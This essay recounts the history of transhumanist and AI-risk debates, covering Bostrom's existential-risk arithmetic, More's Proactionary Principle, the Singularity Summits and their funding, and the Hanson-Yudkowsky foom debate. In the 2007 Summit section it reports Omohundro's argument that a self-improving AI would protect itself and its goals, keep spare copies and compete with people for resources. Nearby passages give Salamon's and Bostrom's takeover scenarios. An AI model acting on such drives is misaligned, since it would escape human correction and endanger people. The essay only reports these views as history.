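More did not ignore the dangers. He supported narrow precautions, such as nanomachines that stop working without a rare ingredient, and he granted that transhumanists had to keep working on the problem of unfriendly AI. His main remedy was for people to merge with the machines, so that there would be no separate species to fight. But he added that even if relinquishment did improve the odds of survival, it might still be the wrong choice, because he found mere survival "ethically and spiritually inadequate". (More scolded Joy for not doing his reading, and in the same essay had Kurzweil talking to Moravec instead of Searle.)

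That October, *Promise and Peril* (Kurzweil, 2000) called the developments inevitable and recommended ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. Yudkowsky had already made plans to evade any ban on AI research. Bostrom was more sympathetic to Joy, whom he later thanked for discussions, but he too thought that probably nobody could stop a feasible technology with a large market. In 2001 Natasha Vita-More, an artist married to More, announced a political coalition called Pro-Act to defend technology. According to a report that Hughes quotes, its opponents ranged from Joy to Greenpeace.

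### Why trial and error fails

Bostrom presented his own answer at a Foresight Institute gathering in April 2001. The published version, *Existential Risks* (2002), sorted dangers by how many people they affect and how badly. A stolen car, for example, is a loss its owner can endure, while a genocide destroys an entire people. Bostrom called a danger existential if it would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

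People have usually learned to manage dangers, such as car accidents and epidemics, by trial and error. An existential disaster would leave no survivors, or none able to use what they learned. Bostrom concluded that people have to foresee such threats and make sacrifices to prevent them before the first one happens. He also expected markets to supply too little protection, because whoever reduces the risk bears the cost but shares the benefit with everybody. The Extropians, who trusted spontaneous order, had no ready answer to this argument.

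Bostrom's list of ways intelligent life might suddenly die out began with the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology. Badly programmed superintelligence came fourth, after nuclear war and the possibility that we live in a computer simulation and somebody switches it off. He thought it would be "misguided" to put the total probability of an existential disaster below 25 per cent.

The definition also covers outcomes in which people survive. Bostrom counted a permanent "technological arrest" as an existential disaster because humanity would lose most of its potential. Permanent relinquishment would therefore be an existential disaster too. An Extropian could easily accept this, but someone who valued humanity as it is might not.

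Bostrom proposed "differential technological development" rather than a general ban. This meant slowing dangerous technologies while speeding up those that protect against them. For example, researchers should work on vaccines and delay biological weapons as long as possible. He would let governments do much more than the Extropians would. If a country refused to help control self-copying nanomachines, and persuasion failed, he was prepared to endorse a pre-emptive attack on it. Yet he considered it "desirable" to get superintelligence early, because it could help people deal with the other dangers.

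### What a second of delay costs

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, began with an apparently overwhelming case for haste. Stars are burning whether or not anybody uses their energy. He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains 10¹³ stars. An advanced civilisation might get 10⁴² computer operations per second from each star, and he estimated that a human brain performs about 10¹⁷. The region could then run 10¹³ × 10⁴² / 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸ simulated people at once. If each of them lives for a century, every century of delay in settling the region means 10³⁸ fewer lives. A century has about 3 billion seconds, so each second of delay means roughly 3 × 10²⁸ fewer lives, which Bostrom rounded up to 10²⁹.

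Readers who doubt that a simulation can be a person can count only biological humans. At 10 billion per star, the region would hold 10²³ of them, and each second of delay would still lose more than ten trillion possible lives. On either count, settling space one second sooner seems to do more good than almost anything else a person could do.

But a civilisation that starts late loses only the beginning of the future it would lose entirely by dying out. Suppose the settled period would last a billion equally valuable years, and humanity has a chance *p* of reaching it. A delay of *t* years that raises the chance by *d* is worthwhile if (*p* + *d*)(10⁹ − *t*) > *p* × 10⁹, or *t* < 10⁹ × *d* / (*p* + *d*). If *p* is 75 per cent, which matches the lowest risk that Bostrom thought reasonable, an improvement of one percentage point is worth a delay of about 13 million years. Bostrom's own figure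 was "over 10 million years".

Bostrom therefore told utilitarians to make reducing existential risk their first, second, third and fourth priority. This argument favours delay only when delay makes people safer. If a war is likely to break out during the delay, it favours speed. According to the EA Forum's *astronomical waste*, later writers usually use the phrase to mean the loss if humanity never spreads through space, although Bostrom coined it for the loss from spreading late.

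The argument depends on counting people who may never exist. Bostrom also considered a "person-affecting" view, on which people have obligations mainly to those who are alive now or will exist in any case. If nobody now alive will live long enough to benefit from the settlement of space, each of them would lose about 40 years of life in an extinction. Bostrom thought that would be terrible, but comparable to other continuing tragedies such as poverty and disease. If some of them might live to see space settled, perhaps with ageing cured and billions of years ahead of them, they would lose far more by dying early. Either a catastrophe or old age could kill them first, so the speed of technological development matters as well as its safety.

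A rough calculation, which is not Bostrom's, shows how large this difference is. In the early 2000s about 55 million people died each year out of some 6 billion, or 0.9 per cent. If advanced technology would have saved them, and each lost as much by dying early as they would have lost in an extinction, then raising humanity's chances from 75 to 76 per cent is worth a delay of about 17 months, instead of 13 million years.

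Discounting the future has a similar effect. If each year counts for 1 per cent less than the one before, the same improvement is worth about 16 months of delay. Bostrom was right that the loss from delay could remain enormous with some discounting, but the case for putting safety so far ahead of speed holds only if there is almost no discounting.

Max More's complaint about extinction "one by one" was about people already alive, and his reply to Joy did not discuss people who might exist in the future. Anyone who cares mainly about the living has good reason to share his impatience.

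### "With great care, as soon as possible"

In 1998 Bostrom imagined a superintelligence that made park benches, and thought it implausible that anybody would choose to build one. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), he changed the product to paperclips and took the danger more seriously. He now thought well-meaning programmers might build such a machine by making a big mistake in designing its goals.

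He wanted its builders to make friendliness its top goal, which he still expected a machine to keep. The builders would not need to define every detail, because they could ask the machine how people with better minds and a very long time to think would judge an outcome. Yudkowsky made a similar idea the centre of his proposal a year later.

Bostrom's argument about timing resembled Yudkowsky's earlier one for building superintelligence before nanotechnology. Somebody will probably build superintelligence sooner or later, and if nanotechnology comes first, people have to survive both. Suppose, for illustration, that nanotechnology carries a 10 per cent risk of extinction and superintelligence a 20 per cent risk, and that a friendly superintelligence would remove the danger from nanotechnology. The total risk is then 20 per cent if superintelligence comes first, and 1 − (0.9 × 0.8), or 28 per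 cent, if nanotechnology does. Bostrom concluded that people would face the least danger by building superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible".

Care and haste can conflict, as they had in Bostrom's dispute with Yudkowsky over a year's delay. If the extra years of work halved the risk from superintelligence to 10 per cent, the slower route would carry a total risk of 19 per cent, making it slightly safer than the faster one. Bostrom, who had defined existential risk, did not say how much care would justify how much delay, and in 2003 he still favoured getting superintelligence early.

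### More's rules

More developed his own doctrine against other opponents. In February 2004 the Extropy Institute announced an online "Vital Progress Summit" to answer a report by President Bush's bioethics council, which the institute considered ultraconservative, and to oppose the "precautionary principle" (Extropy Institute, *Artists for Smart Biotechnology! Press Release*, 2004). Under the version of the principle that More attacked, people should take precautions against a possible harm before science has established it, and whoever wants to go ahead bears the burden of proof.

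More, in *The Proactionary Principle* (2004), objected that people who reason this way imagine the worst that a technology could do and ignore the harm of going without it. Had earlier generations followed the precautionary principle, he thought, they would have had no chlorinated water, electricity or X-rays. His alternative had seven rules:

1. Anyone who wants to restrict a technology bears the burden of proof.
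2. Judge risks by the available science, not by popular perception.
3. Deal with known and proven threats before hypothetical ones.
4. Treat technological risks in the same way as natural ones, and count the benefits of technology in full.
5. Count what people lose by abandoning a technology, and the risks of whatever they use instead.
6. Consider restrictions only if the possible harm is both significantly probable and severe, allow for people's ability to adapt, and keep any restriction in proportion.
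7. In choosing between restrictions, put intelligent life before other species, human health before the environment, immediate and more certain threats before distant and less certain ones, and irreversible harm before temporary harm.

In a July 2005 lecture, More (2006) applied these ideas to nanotechnology, the danger at the top of Bostrom's list, and again put the freedom to innovate first. That November, in *The Proactionary Principle*, More (2005) asked members of extropy-chat, the successor to the old mailing list, to comment on a version with ten rules. Most of the additions were procedural, such as using disinterested experts and setting a date to reconsider each decision.

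Finney (2005) welcomed the Principle but worried that regulators would undermine it. Regulators get the blame for allowing something harmful but little or no reward for allowing something useful, so they will tend to be too cautious whatever the official policy is.

Yudkowsky (2005) joined the discussion within six hours of More's message. He thought More's approach suited medicines. Tens of millions of people die every year anyway, so a regulator who approves useful drugs and occasionally makes a fatal mistake can save more lives than one who always waits. He argued that extinction is different because humanity could not recover from it, and he called the Principle "the creed of someone who can never really be hurt". He compared the species to a person who does not age but can still have accidents. If each year brought a 1 per cent risk of extinction, humanity's chance of lasting a century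 would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 per cent, and its chance of lasting a thousand years about 1 in 23,000. Humanity could survive such a risk only by making the dangerous period short.

Yudkowsky was also criticising himself. He had written a careful analysis of risks and benefits for *Creating Friendly AI*, and later realised that it would not have kept him alive. He wrote that anybody can do such an analysis by putting numbers on their ignorance, but that surviving takes knowledge that may be very hard to get.

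His objection looks right when one applies More's rules to an experiment with one chance in a thousand of killing everybody. Some of the rules favor allowing it. The danger is hypothetical, the experiment's critics bear the burden of proof but cannot point to an earlier case, and one in a thousand may not count as a significant probability. More's promise to reconsider later doesn't help if the experiment goes wrong, because nobody would be left to do it. Other rules weigh against the experiment, since More gives priority to irreversible harm and wants people to choose the measure with the highest expected value. With 6 billion people alive, the experiment means 6 million expected deaths, far more than a side effect that is certain to kill a thousand. But he also tells people to reach the highest expected value by putting more certain threats first, which here would mean dealing with the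 side effect, so his instructions contradict each other.

More comes closest to an answer when he gives priority to irreversible harm and allows restrictions in proportion to the danger. He strengthened the rules slightly in March 2008. *The Proactionary Principle* (2008) begins from the maxim that progress "should not bow to fear", and now requires people to reconsider decisions soon enough to correct their mistakes. That requirement helps with a danger that grows gradually, but not with one that kills everybody the first time it occurs.

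He could also have denied that such a danger was likely. In 1998 he had expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". If he was right, people would have time to notice problems and could rely on what he called "learning by acting". They would not have that time if an AI could improve itself in days. The disagreement over precaution was therefore partly the older, unsettled disagreement over how fast AI would improve.

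### Two organisations, and one closing

Bostrom organised the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, or in 1997 according to Hughes, who later became its executive director. Many European transhumanists did not share the Extropians' enthusiasm for doing without a state. Some people had left the Extropians' list because of its vicious arguments, and several academics wanted a journal and a recognised field of study. The Association offered them a broader movement, open to people with different political views.

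By 2006 some critics were calling the World Transhumanist Association socialist. Hughes (2006), who had belonged to the Democratic Socialists of America since 1980, replied in *Politics of the WTA* with two polls of the Association's members. In 2003, 23 per cent chose a libertarian label of some kind and 14 per cent a socialist one, and in 2005 the figures were 22 and 17 per cent. Libertarians and anarchists had been a majority in the 2002 poll of the Extropians list, so the two groups differed politically. But the Extropy Institute was an affiliate of the Association, which had More and Vita-More as honorary vice-chairs.

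On 3 May 2006, *Extropy Institute's Future* (Vita-More, 2006) told members that the Institute considered its mission "essentially completed" and that the board had voted unanimously to close it. The website would become a library, and the next task was to promote the Proactionary Principle. Reason's *Extropy Institute Closes* wished the founders luck, and its writer disclosed that his car's number plate read EXTROPY. History News Network's *Extropy Institute closing doors* (2006), by a libertarian blogger, put the word "victory" in quotation marks. A commenter on Fight Aging!'s *Chapter's End* begged readers not to let Marxists take over transhumanism through the World Transhumanist Association, and advertised his own society.

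The disagreement over risk explains very little of this. Bostrom's association was several years older than either doctrine, and Hughes traces it to complaints about libertarianism and bad manners, not about neglect of extinction. The founding declaration did warn of extinction, but More had helped to write it. Politics is therefore the better explanation for the Association's founding. It explains the Institute's closing less well, because the two organisations were still allied and Vita-More mentioned no quarrel over politics or risk in her announcement. She didn't mention money either, but the Institute had been just scraping by in 1995. Its leaders may have called their work complete because they were short of money or energy, but this is only a guess.

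Their views of risk better explain what people chose to work on. More and Vita-More thought the main danger to the future came from people who wanted to stop technology, such as Joy, Bush's council and the scholar Francis Fukuyama, who had called transhumanism the world's most dangerous idea. Bostrom and Yudkowsky were more afraid of what the technology itself might do. All four could still oppose a ban together, and none had left an organisation over the difference. But the Extropy Institute had held its last Extro conference in 2001, and the Singularity Institute held its first Summit in the month the Extropy Institute closed.

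## The Singularity Summits of 2006 to 2012: who shared the stage and who paid

Max More spoke at the first Singularity Summit, in Stanford University's Memorial Auditorium, on 13 May 2006, ten days after the Extropy Institute announced that it was closing. Bostrom, Drexler and Yudkowsky were also on the programme, so people who had argued by email for years now shared a public stage. Admission was free. Yudkowsky (2006), in *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*, sent SL4 the press release a month beforehand and told members to reserve seats quickly.

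Stanford's Symbolic Systems Program, which studies minds and computers together, hosted the summit. The co-sponsors were the Singularity Institute, a student transhumanist group, a design studio, the biotechnology company United Therapeutics, the hedge fund Clarium Capital and the website KurzweilAI.net. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal who ran Clarium, moderated the day with Tyler Emerson, the Institute's executive director. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who owned KurzweilAI.net, gave the main speech.

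Kurzweil had recently published a best-seller, *The Singularity Is Near*. In the press release he predicted that by 2029 computers would pass the Turing test, meaning they could pass for human in conversation, and that by the 2040s civilisation would be "billions of times more intelligent". He based these dates on models of technological progress he had used for more than 25 years.

The organisers also published a question for each of nine speakers. They asked Kurzweil whether the takeoff would be gradual or rapid, and how humans would stay in control. They asked More whether people's ethical and emotional intelligence would keep up with their other abilities, and Yudkowsky how to shape the intelligence explosion "for the benefit of humanity". Kurzweil's forecast was mostly about when the change would come. Yudkowsky's question makes sense only if the intelligence explosion could go badly,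 and he told a newspaper reporter, in an article reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society, that it could be "very, very bad if we get it wrong".

Bostrom asked whether superintelligence would help to reduce existential risks, such as a war fought with nanotechnology, but he also treated it as a possible source of such risks. According to the transcript, *Bostrom talk on X-Risk and AI transcribed* (Bostrom, 2007), he repeated his warning that "badly programmed superintelligence" might wipe out humanity. He thought this was easier to imagine in a rapid takeoff but could also happen in a slower one. He quoted some alarming estimates, including the astronomer Martin Rees's 50 per cent chance of disaster within a century. Then he admitted that all such numbers were more or less arbitrary, and that people who think the risk is high are more likely to write books about it.

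### The critics on the first programme

Todd Davies, associate director of the Stanford programme, said that some people saw the Singularity as a good thing and "work to hasten its arrival", while others thought it unlikely, or even dangerous and undesirable. This described the speakers fairly, but not the Singularity Institute, which thought a superintelligence would be dangerous by default and still wanted to build the first one.

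The organisers had invited doubters, including the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, author of *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, who spoke straight after Kurzweil. Hofstadter was sceptical of the scenario but said it would be "hugely irresponsible" for scientists not to look into it. One audience member, writing in *Is the singularity near?*, thought his best point was that the subject needed much more rigorous discussion. The writer saw little science in it so far, and noticed that Drexler looked bored and did not come back after lunch.

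Bill McKibben, an environmental writer who had published a book against re-engineering human beings, gave a talk called "Being good enough". He spoke from Maine, and the audience in California watched him on a life-size 3D display. Sebastian Thrun, the director of Stanford's AI laboratory, said little about the Singularity. He described Stanley, his team's robotic car, which had won a race the year before, and left the audience to judge how far AI had come.

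### Seven programmes

The Summit was held in the San Francisco Bay Area until 2008 and then alternated between there and New York. MIRI's *Singularity Summit* lists the recordings from all seven years, and Timelines gives the dates. The table sorts the 127 talks on MIRI's list by subject, leaving out panels, debates, interviews and introductions.

| Year | Date and place | Dangers, ethics or control of AI | Building AI or robots, or copying brains | Everything else |
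|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 13 May, Stanford | 4 | 1 | 6 |
| 2007 | 8–9 September, San Francisco | 4 | 5 | 10 |
| 2008 | 25 October, San Jose | 0 | 4 | 9 |
| 2009 | 3–4 October, New York | 3 | 6 | 17 |
| 2010 | 14–15 August, San Francisco | 1 | 5 | 14 |
| 2011 | 15–16 October, New York | 2 | 5 | 16 |
| 2012 | 13–14 October, San Francisco | 2 | 2 | 11 |
| Total | | 16 | 28 | 83 |

Sorting talks by title is imprecise. The last column includes Chalmers's "Simulation and the singularity", although the paper he published afterwards discusses AI safety at length. The first column includes ambiguous titles such as David Brin's "So you want to make gods. Now why would that bother anybody?" The list also omits a 2010 debate about simulating living things, which appears in *Comprehensive List of All Singularity Summit Talks and Video Links*. That second list, however, omits Yudkowsky's talk from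 the same year.

Reclassifying a few talks with ambiguous titles would not change the general picture. About one talk in eight was about whether AI would be dangerous or how to make it safe, and two-thirds were about neither that subject nor how to build AI. In 2008 Esther Dyson spoke about personal genomics, in 2010 a speaker described a mouse that regenerates tissue, and in 2011 a Russian speaker presented a project to achieve immortality by 2045. Talks on the Institute's own subject, AI risk and safety, also became less common. They made up 8 of the 30 talks in the first two years and 8 of the 97 after that.

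A smaller group of talks covered building AI, and some of those speakers went on to do it. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg both spoke in 2010, when they were starting DeepMind, and used the Summit to meet Thiel. Hassabis spoke about combining brain science with machine learning, and Legg spoke about measuring intelligence.

### San Francisco, 2007

The second Summit was the most devoted to AI. Bailey (2007) reported on it for the libertarian magazine *Reason* in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*. Yudkowsky divided believers in the Singularity into three schools in his talk. He was conciliatory, and told the audience that their three ideas did not require each other but did "support each other".

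Peter Voss, who ran an AI company, expected AI to cut costs, end poverty in developing countries and even help people make better moral choices. He asked the audience to imagine machines equal to 100,000 scientists working day and night on ageing. He thought human-level AI was almost certain within ten years and quite likely within five. (Neither date held.)

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro spoke about the same kind of machine and was much less reassuring. In *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, Omohundro (2007) argued that a self-improving AI would come to resemble the perfectly rational agent of economic theory, and would therefore have four drives whatever its goals were. It would use its resources efficiently, protect itself and its goals, for example by keeping spare copies, and look for new ways to achieve its goals. It would also try to acquire more resources, which could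 put it in competition with people. Omohundro's remedy was to teach machines the highest human values, such as love and compassion. This was close to what Hibbard had proposed on SL4, and it faces the objection Yudkowsky had made there, that a machine can seem to have learned a value when it has not.

Other speakers disagreed about whether progress was accelerating. Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, pointed out that the world economy had grown at a fairly steady 1.6 per cent a year for a century, and that life expectancy showed no acceleration. Kurzweil, who took part by video, answered that his forecasts were mainly about information technology, and that economic statistics miss how much better products have become. Both points are reasonable, but Kurzweil conceded a lot with the first, because he was predicting that computers would transform everything else.

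James Hughes of the World Transhumanist Association suggested that if AI was as dangerous as nuclear weapons, perhaps only governments should own it. Bailey disliked this idea because he considered governments "superhuman psychopaths" themselves and doubted anyone could stop people from building AI in secret. He concluded that everyone should hope the Singularity Institute would create a friendly AI first. The Institute had therefore persuaded at least one journalist of its basic strategy, in a report that gave the hopeful speakers equal space.

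### New York, 2009

Anna Salamon, a researcher at the Institute, gave the first full talk of the 2009 Summit, *Shaping the intelligence explosion*. Just before it, the host thanked a genome-sequencing company for its sponsorship and mentioned a prize that included two years of "cryogenic storage". According to a rough transcript of the talk, Salamon told the audience that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion would kill them.

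Unlike Kurzweil, Salamon said she would not rely on Moore's law, the steady growth in the power of computer chips, or on any other argument from accelerating change. She argued that a powerful intelligence rearranges its surroundings to suit its goals, and that most rearrangements of people, or of the things they need, would be fatal. Some people hoped that machines would keep humans as trading partners, but she answered that even a machine that wanted trading partners could probably design better ones. Others hoped that it would ignore people as people ignore ants, but she pointed out that humans have left less of nature alone as they have found more uses for it. She thought a controlled intelligence explosion could save everything people value, though it would be difficult and would have to succeed the first time.

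On the second day Thiel asked the audience to choose the greatest of seven threats to humanity. *Singularity Summit Coverage* (Notaro, 2009) lists them as Iranian nuclear weapons, biological terrorism, unfriendly robots, a totalitarian world state, global warming, nanotechnology out of control, and the Singularity not happening soon enough. Notaro raised his hand for the last one, "with all seriousness", because he thought a superintelligence could solve most of the other problems.

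Thiel seems to have agreed with him. Discover's *Singularity Summit 2009* calls his talk pessimistic overall. He said that modern economies had borrowed against growth that depended on new technology, and he doubted that the technology was arriving. He told the audience to look at the science fiction of the 1950s and notice how little the world had changed. When somebody asked what would happen if only the rich got the new inventions, he said he was more worried that nobody would get them. Thiel was one of the main supporters of an institute that feared badly designed AI, but in this talk he emphasised the danger that progress would be too slow.

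Kurzweil's view was closer to the Institute's than his reputation suggests. That morning he had called unfriendly AI the biggest threat to humanity, because of its intelligence. He wanted friendly AI, but he also wanted people to merge with the technology, which explains most of his confidence. If humans become the superintelligence, they do not have to design the goals of a separate one. More had given Joy the same answer, which works only if people can enhance themselves as fast as others can build machines from scratch.

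Near the end of that day, Aubrey de Grey, who researches ways to stop ageing, joined Yudkowsky and Thiel on a panel with no particular topic. Michael Vassar, the Institute's president, began by asking when each had realised he wanted to change the world. The New Atlantis (2009), a journal critical of transhumanism, reported their answers. Thiel had always wanted to be an entrepreneur, and found it natural to join in once he learned about the Singularity. De Grey had wanted to be a pianist until he realised the world already had plenty. Later he was horrified to discover that nobody was trying to stop ageing. Yudkowsky shrugged and said that once he had seen the problem, "it never occurred to me not to save the world". A few people laughed or clapped. The reporter found Yudkowsky condescending and thought the audience was uncomfortable with him.

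Vassar then asked what they would work on if they were not working on the Singularity. Yudkowsky chose human rationality, Thiel chose the harm that competition can do, and de Grey chose existential risks "besides aging", in the reporter's paraphrase. At the first Summit, Bostrom had used ageing as an example of something that is not an existential risk. He said it may kill everybody now alive, but a later generation can still cure it if this one fails. De Grey and Bostrom were using the same term for different priorities, and anyone who counts ageing as an existential risk has a strong reason to hurry.

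Nobody on the panel seems to have pursued this. The closest the panel came to an argument was over how to treat people who defend ageing. De Grey recommended embarrassing them, while Thiel preferred to explain his reasons to them, because they might have deep-seated reasons of their own.

### What reporters made of the mixture

Outsiders mostly noticed Kurzweil. In 2009 the master of ceremonies introduced him as the reason everyone was there, and The New Atlantis compared his closing remarks to a king coming down after the play to give his judgment. He ran 20 minutes over, though every other speaker that day had kept to time. Myers (2009) described "wild applause" for Kurzweil in *Machine Intelligence*, an article for *Forbes*. Brad Templeton was also a favourite; he showed videos of robotic cars and promised that they would not drink and drive. Myers quoted Vassar's prediction that humans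 would be as powerless after the Singularity as jellyfish are today, but she thought the speakers seemed to have people's best interests at heart, though their vision was a little horrifying at times.

The mixture made it easy to miss that the Institute disagreed with its most famous speaker. John Horgan, a science writer who debated Kurzweil on stage at the 2008 Summit, interviewed Yudkowsky the same year. In Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, he admitted that the interview had gone badly because he had taken Yudkowsky for a disciple of Kurzweil. If a speaker could make this mistake, many people in the audience probably made it too.

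Mic's *Human Immortality* likewise describes "a striking aura of exuberance" at the last Summit under the Institute, in October 2012, among several hundred people, most of them young white men with technical backgrounds. Luke Muehlhauser, by then the Institute's executive director, told them that advanced AI was unlikely to suit humanity's goals unless somebody developed new mathematics to make it friendly. The psychologist Steven Pinker, who had earlier said there was no reason to expect the Singularity, did not mention it and argued that violence had declined over the centuries. Kurzweil spoke next and used Pinker's figures as more evidence for his own law of accelerating progress.

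A man in his sixties then asked Kurzweil, "Do you think we'll make it?", meaning live long enough to live forever. Kurzweil, who was about the same age, thought they had a very good chance. The reporter doubted that anyone could know what would follow such a break in history, and later asked Kurzweil whether health and wealth would keep improving after it. Kurzweil grinned, paused and said they would. Hanson and Bostrom had spent weeks on a version of this question in 1998.

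### The money

Thiel's support began shortly before the first Summit. Between 20 December 2005 and 19 February 2006 he matched donations to the Institute up to 100,000 dollars, and donors gave enough to claim the full amount. The combined 200,000 dollars was two-thirds of what Yudkowsky had wanted for his project in 2000. Thiel joined the Institute's board of advisors on 13 February 2006. Timelines records that he and later his foundation remained important funders until 2015.

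Fight Aging!'s *The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th* credited Emerson with winning Thiel over and predicted that Thiel's name would carry great weight with other wealthy people. Emerson wrote in to correct this, saying that Thiel had become involved partly because he was impressed by the Institute's aims, and especially by Yudkowsky's work. He also insisted that the Summit was Stanford's event, not the Institute's. In August 2007, however, Emerson wrote in *The Singularity Summit 2007, September 8th-9th, San Francisco, CA* that he had created the Summit.

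Tickets in 2007 cost 50 dollars, including two lunches and a reception. Emerson said that similar events usually cost hundreds and that he had kept the price low to attract a large audience. Abate (2007), in *Public meeting will re-examine future of artificial intelligence*, expected more than 700 people, but Bailey put the number at about 600. If all of them paid, ticket sales came to about 30,000 dollars. Two years later a weekend ticket cost 498 dollars and more than 800 people came. At full price, that would be about 400,000 dollars before the costs of the hall and the speakers, but the true figure was probably lower because speakers and journalists do not usually buy tickets.

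Two former employees stole nearly $119,000 from the Institute in 2009. An intern, Amy Willey, uncovered the theft that November. She soon became chief operating officer and produced the Summits from 2010 to 2012.

Some people in the audience could afford to give far more than the price of a ticket. In 2006 Bostrom directly addressed the "philanthropists in attendance". He described an experiment in which the number of birds made almost no difference to how much people offered to save them from drowning in oil, with averages of 80 dollars for 2,000 birds, 78 dollars for 20,000 and 88 dollars for 200,000. He warned donors against ignoring scale in the same way, arguing that even a tiny reduction in existential risk might be worth more than anything else they could buy. At the 2009 Summit Myers met two hedge fund managers who had flown in from London because they considered the Singularity vital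 to their long-term investments. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, helped to match 125,000 dollars of gifts to the Institute in the winter of 2010–2011 and spoke at the next two Summits.

### Why worriers ran a conference for enthusiasts

Before the first Summit, Kip, a reader of Fight Aging!, asked Emerson about the "tension between your enthusiasm and your pessimism". People close to the Institute had told Kip that they were terribly afraid of a disaster, but the Institute still stated on its website that it existed "to accelerate the arrival of the Singularity". If the Singularity was likely to be so dreadful, Kip asked, why not try to delay it, even for a day?

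Emerson admitted that parts of the website were four or five years out of date. He was not confident that an intelligence explosion would go well, and disliked having to say so. He thought somebody would probably build a self-improving machine one day, so he wanted to raise enough money and interest to hire very gifted researchers to find out whether Friendly AI was possible. He thanked Kip for the discussion but did not take up the idea of a delay.

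A conference for enthusiasts suited this plan because the Institute needed donors and researchers, and people already excited about superintelligence were the most likely to take it seriously. In December 2012 IDSIA, a Swiss AI laboratory, circulated a notice in which the Institute called itself a networking centre for scientists, entrepreneurs and investors. The notice gave the Summit's attendance as about 1,000 and listed the magazines that had covered it.

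The Summit also made the Institute look respectable. *The Singularity Wars* (Fox, 2013), a history by a longtime follower of the Institute, called the Summit the Institute's main public relations tool. Well-known scientists showed that they took the Institute seriously by attending, even if they disagreed with it. Kurzweil's name was useful in the same way, and for some years the Institute listed him as a board member. Muehlhauser later looked through the minutes and concluded that for most of that time Kurzweil had not known he was on the board, because of a misunderstanding with Emerson.

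It is less clear how many researchers the Summits produced. Winning over Chalmers was a considerable success, but the Institute reported in 2009 that many of its visiting fellows had first found it through LessWrong. Muehlhauser thought that writing about high technology had attracted too few people who could think about the future in "non-crazy ways", and that the essays on rationality had done better. The Summits probably did more for the Institute's reputation and finances than for its research.

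### The sale

On 6 December 2012 Singularity University (2012) announced that it had bought the Summit. Kurzweil was the university's co-founder and chancellor. It taught business leaders and students about fast-moving technologies at a NASA site in California. The purchase included the Singularity Institute's name and web address, so the Institute had to rename itself. The new owner planned to expand the Summit around its own courses, which ranged from energy and medicine to entrepreneurship and design. Neither side announced the price.

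Muehlhauser explained that the word "Singularity" had broadened since 2000. In the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), he described the previous 12 years as largely "movement-building" and said this had succeeded well enough for the institute to turn to research. Most of the money from the sale would go into a separate fund for a Friendly AI team. The newsletter also thanked eight donors who had promised to match new gifts, including Jeff Bone, presumably the same man who had criticised Friendliness on SL4 in 2001.

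Insiders were pleased. Fox wrote that the Summit had "always" been off-topic for the Institute and closer in spirit to Singularity University, because speakers talked about whatever advanced ideas interested them. He added that even the Institute's own speakers often strayed into rationality and the scientific process. The programmes from 2008 onwards support his claim, though "always" is too strong for the first two years. A donor who commented on his article had found it "bizarre" to give stage time to people who did not really agree with the Institute, and now expected to donate more.

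Fox joked that there had been no Singularity wars because the two organisations had settled the matter with a sale. Singularity University did not continue the Summit in its old form. According to Timelines, EA Global took on some of the Summit's character. EA Global is the conference of effective altruists, who try to find how to do the most good with their time and money. Amy Willey also organised EA Global in some years.

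## The disputes of 2007 to 2013 that separated builders, sceptics and safety researchers

While the Singularity Institute held its Summits, three people who knew it well argued publicly that it was mistaken. Robin Hanson doubted that a single project could overtake the rest of the world. Ben Goertzel, the Institute's director of research, wanted to build the machines it warned about. Holden Karnofsky, a charity evaluator, advised donors not to give to it. None of them was hostile. Hanson shared a blog with Yudkowsky, Goertzel enjoyed the Summits, and Karnofsky had read most of Yudkowsky's essays on rationality and liked them.

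### One team against the world

In 1998 Hanson had complained that he could find no coherent published case for a sudden takeoff. On 12 November 2008 he reopened the question on Overcoming Bias, and he and Yudkowsky argued about it there for weeks. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the posts in more than 700 pages, with guest contributions by Carl Shulman and James Miller. "Foom" was their word for an AI improving its own abilities very quickly.

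Hanson accepted that economic growth could become much faster, but he doubted that one team or one machine would get far enough ahead to take over from everybody else. He estimated that the economy of hunters doubled about every 250,000 years, that of farmers about every 900 years, and that the industrial economy doubles about every 15 years. If the next change speeds up growth by as much as either of the last two did, the economy will double every few weeks or months.

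Hanson asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool, which has found a set of tools useful for improving one another. It sells almost nothing and keeps improving its tools in private until its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that this had even a tiny chance of working. Yudkowsky answered that the invention would have to be on the scale of animal or human brains, since farming set too low a standard. He said he would also distrust an UberTool that talked about return on investment, because people who really believed in such a plan would behave differently.

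Hanson's best example was a real team, led by Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart saw that people could use computers to build better computer tools, then use those to build still better ones. In 1968 his group showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart was years ahead of nearly everyone, and his skilled team was using its own tools to improve them. Yet he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Its tools had not made it radically productive, even at making tools. Hanson concluded that a few key insights are rarely enough, because most tools also need thousands of small ones, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

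Yudkowsky thought that Engelbart's loop left out the most important part, because it improved the tools but not the brains using them. An AI that rewrites itself would improve the intelligence that makes the improvements. He compared this to the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. As long as each neutron led to fewer than one new neutron on average, the reaction died away. When the average reached 1.0006, output doubled every two minutes. He argued that self-improvement should likewise either peter out or take off, and that steady growth would require returns to diminish at exactly the right rate.

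His best example was the human brain. Natural selection had no foresight and did not act more strongly on humans than on other animals, and human brains are built much like those of chimpanzees. But a fairly small change in brain design gave humans control of the planet.

### Where the two models differ

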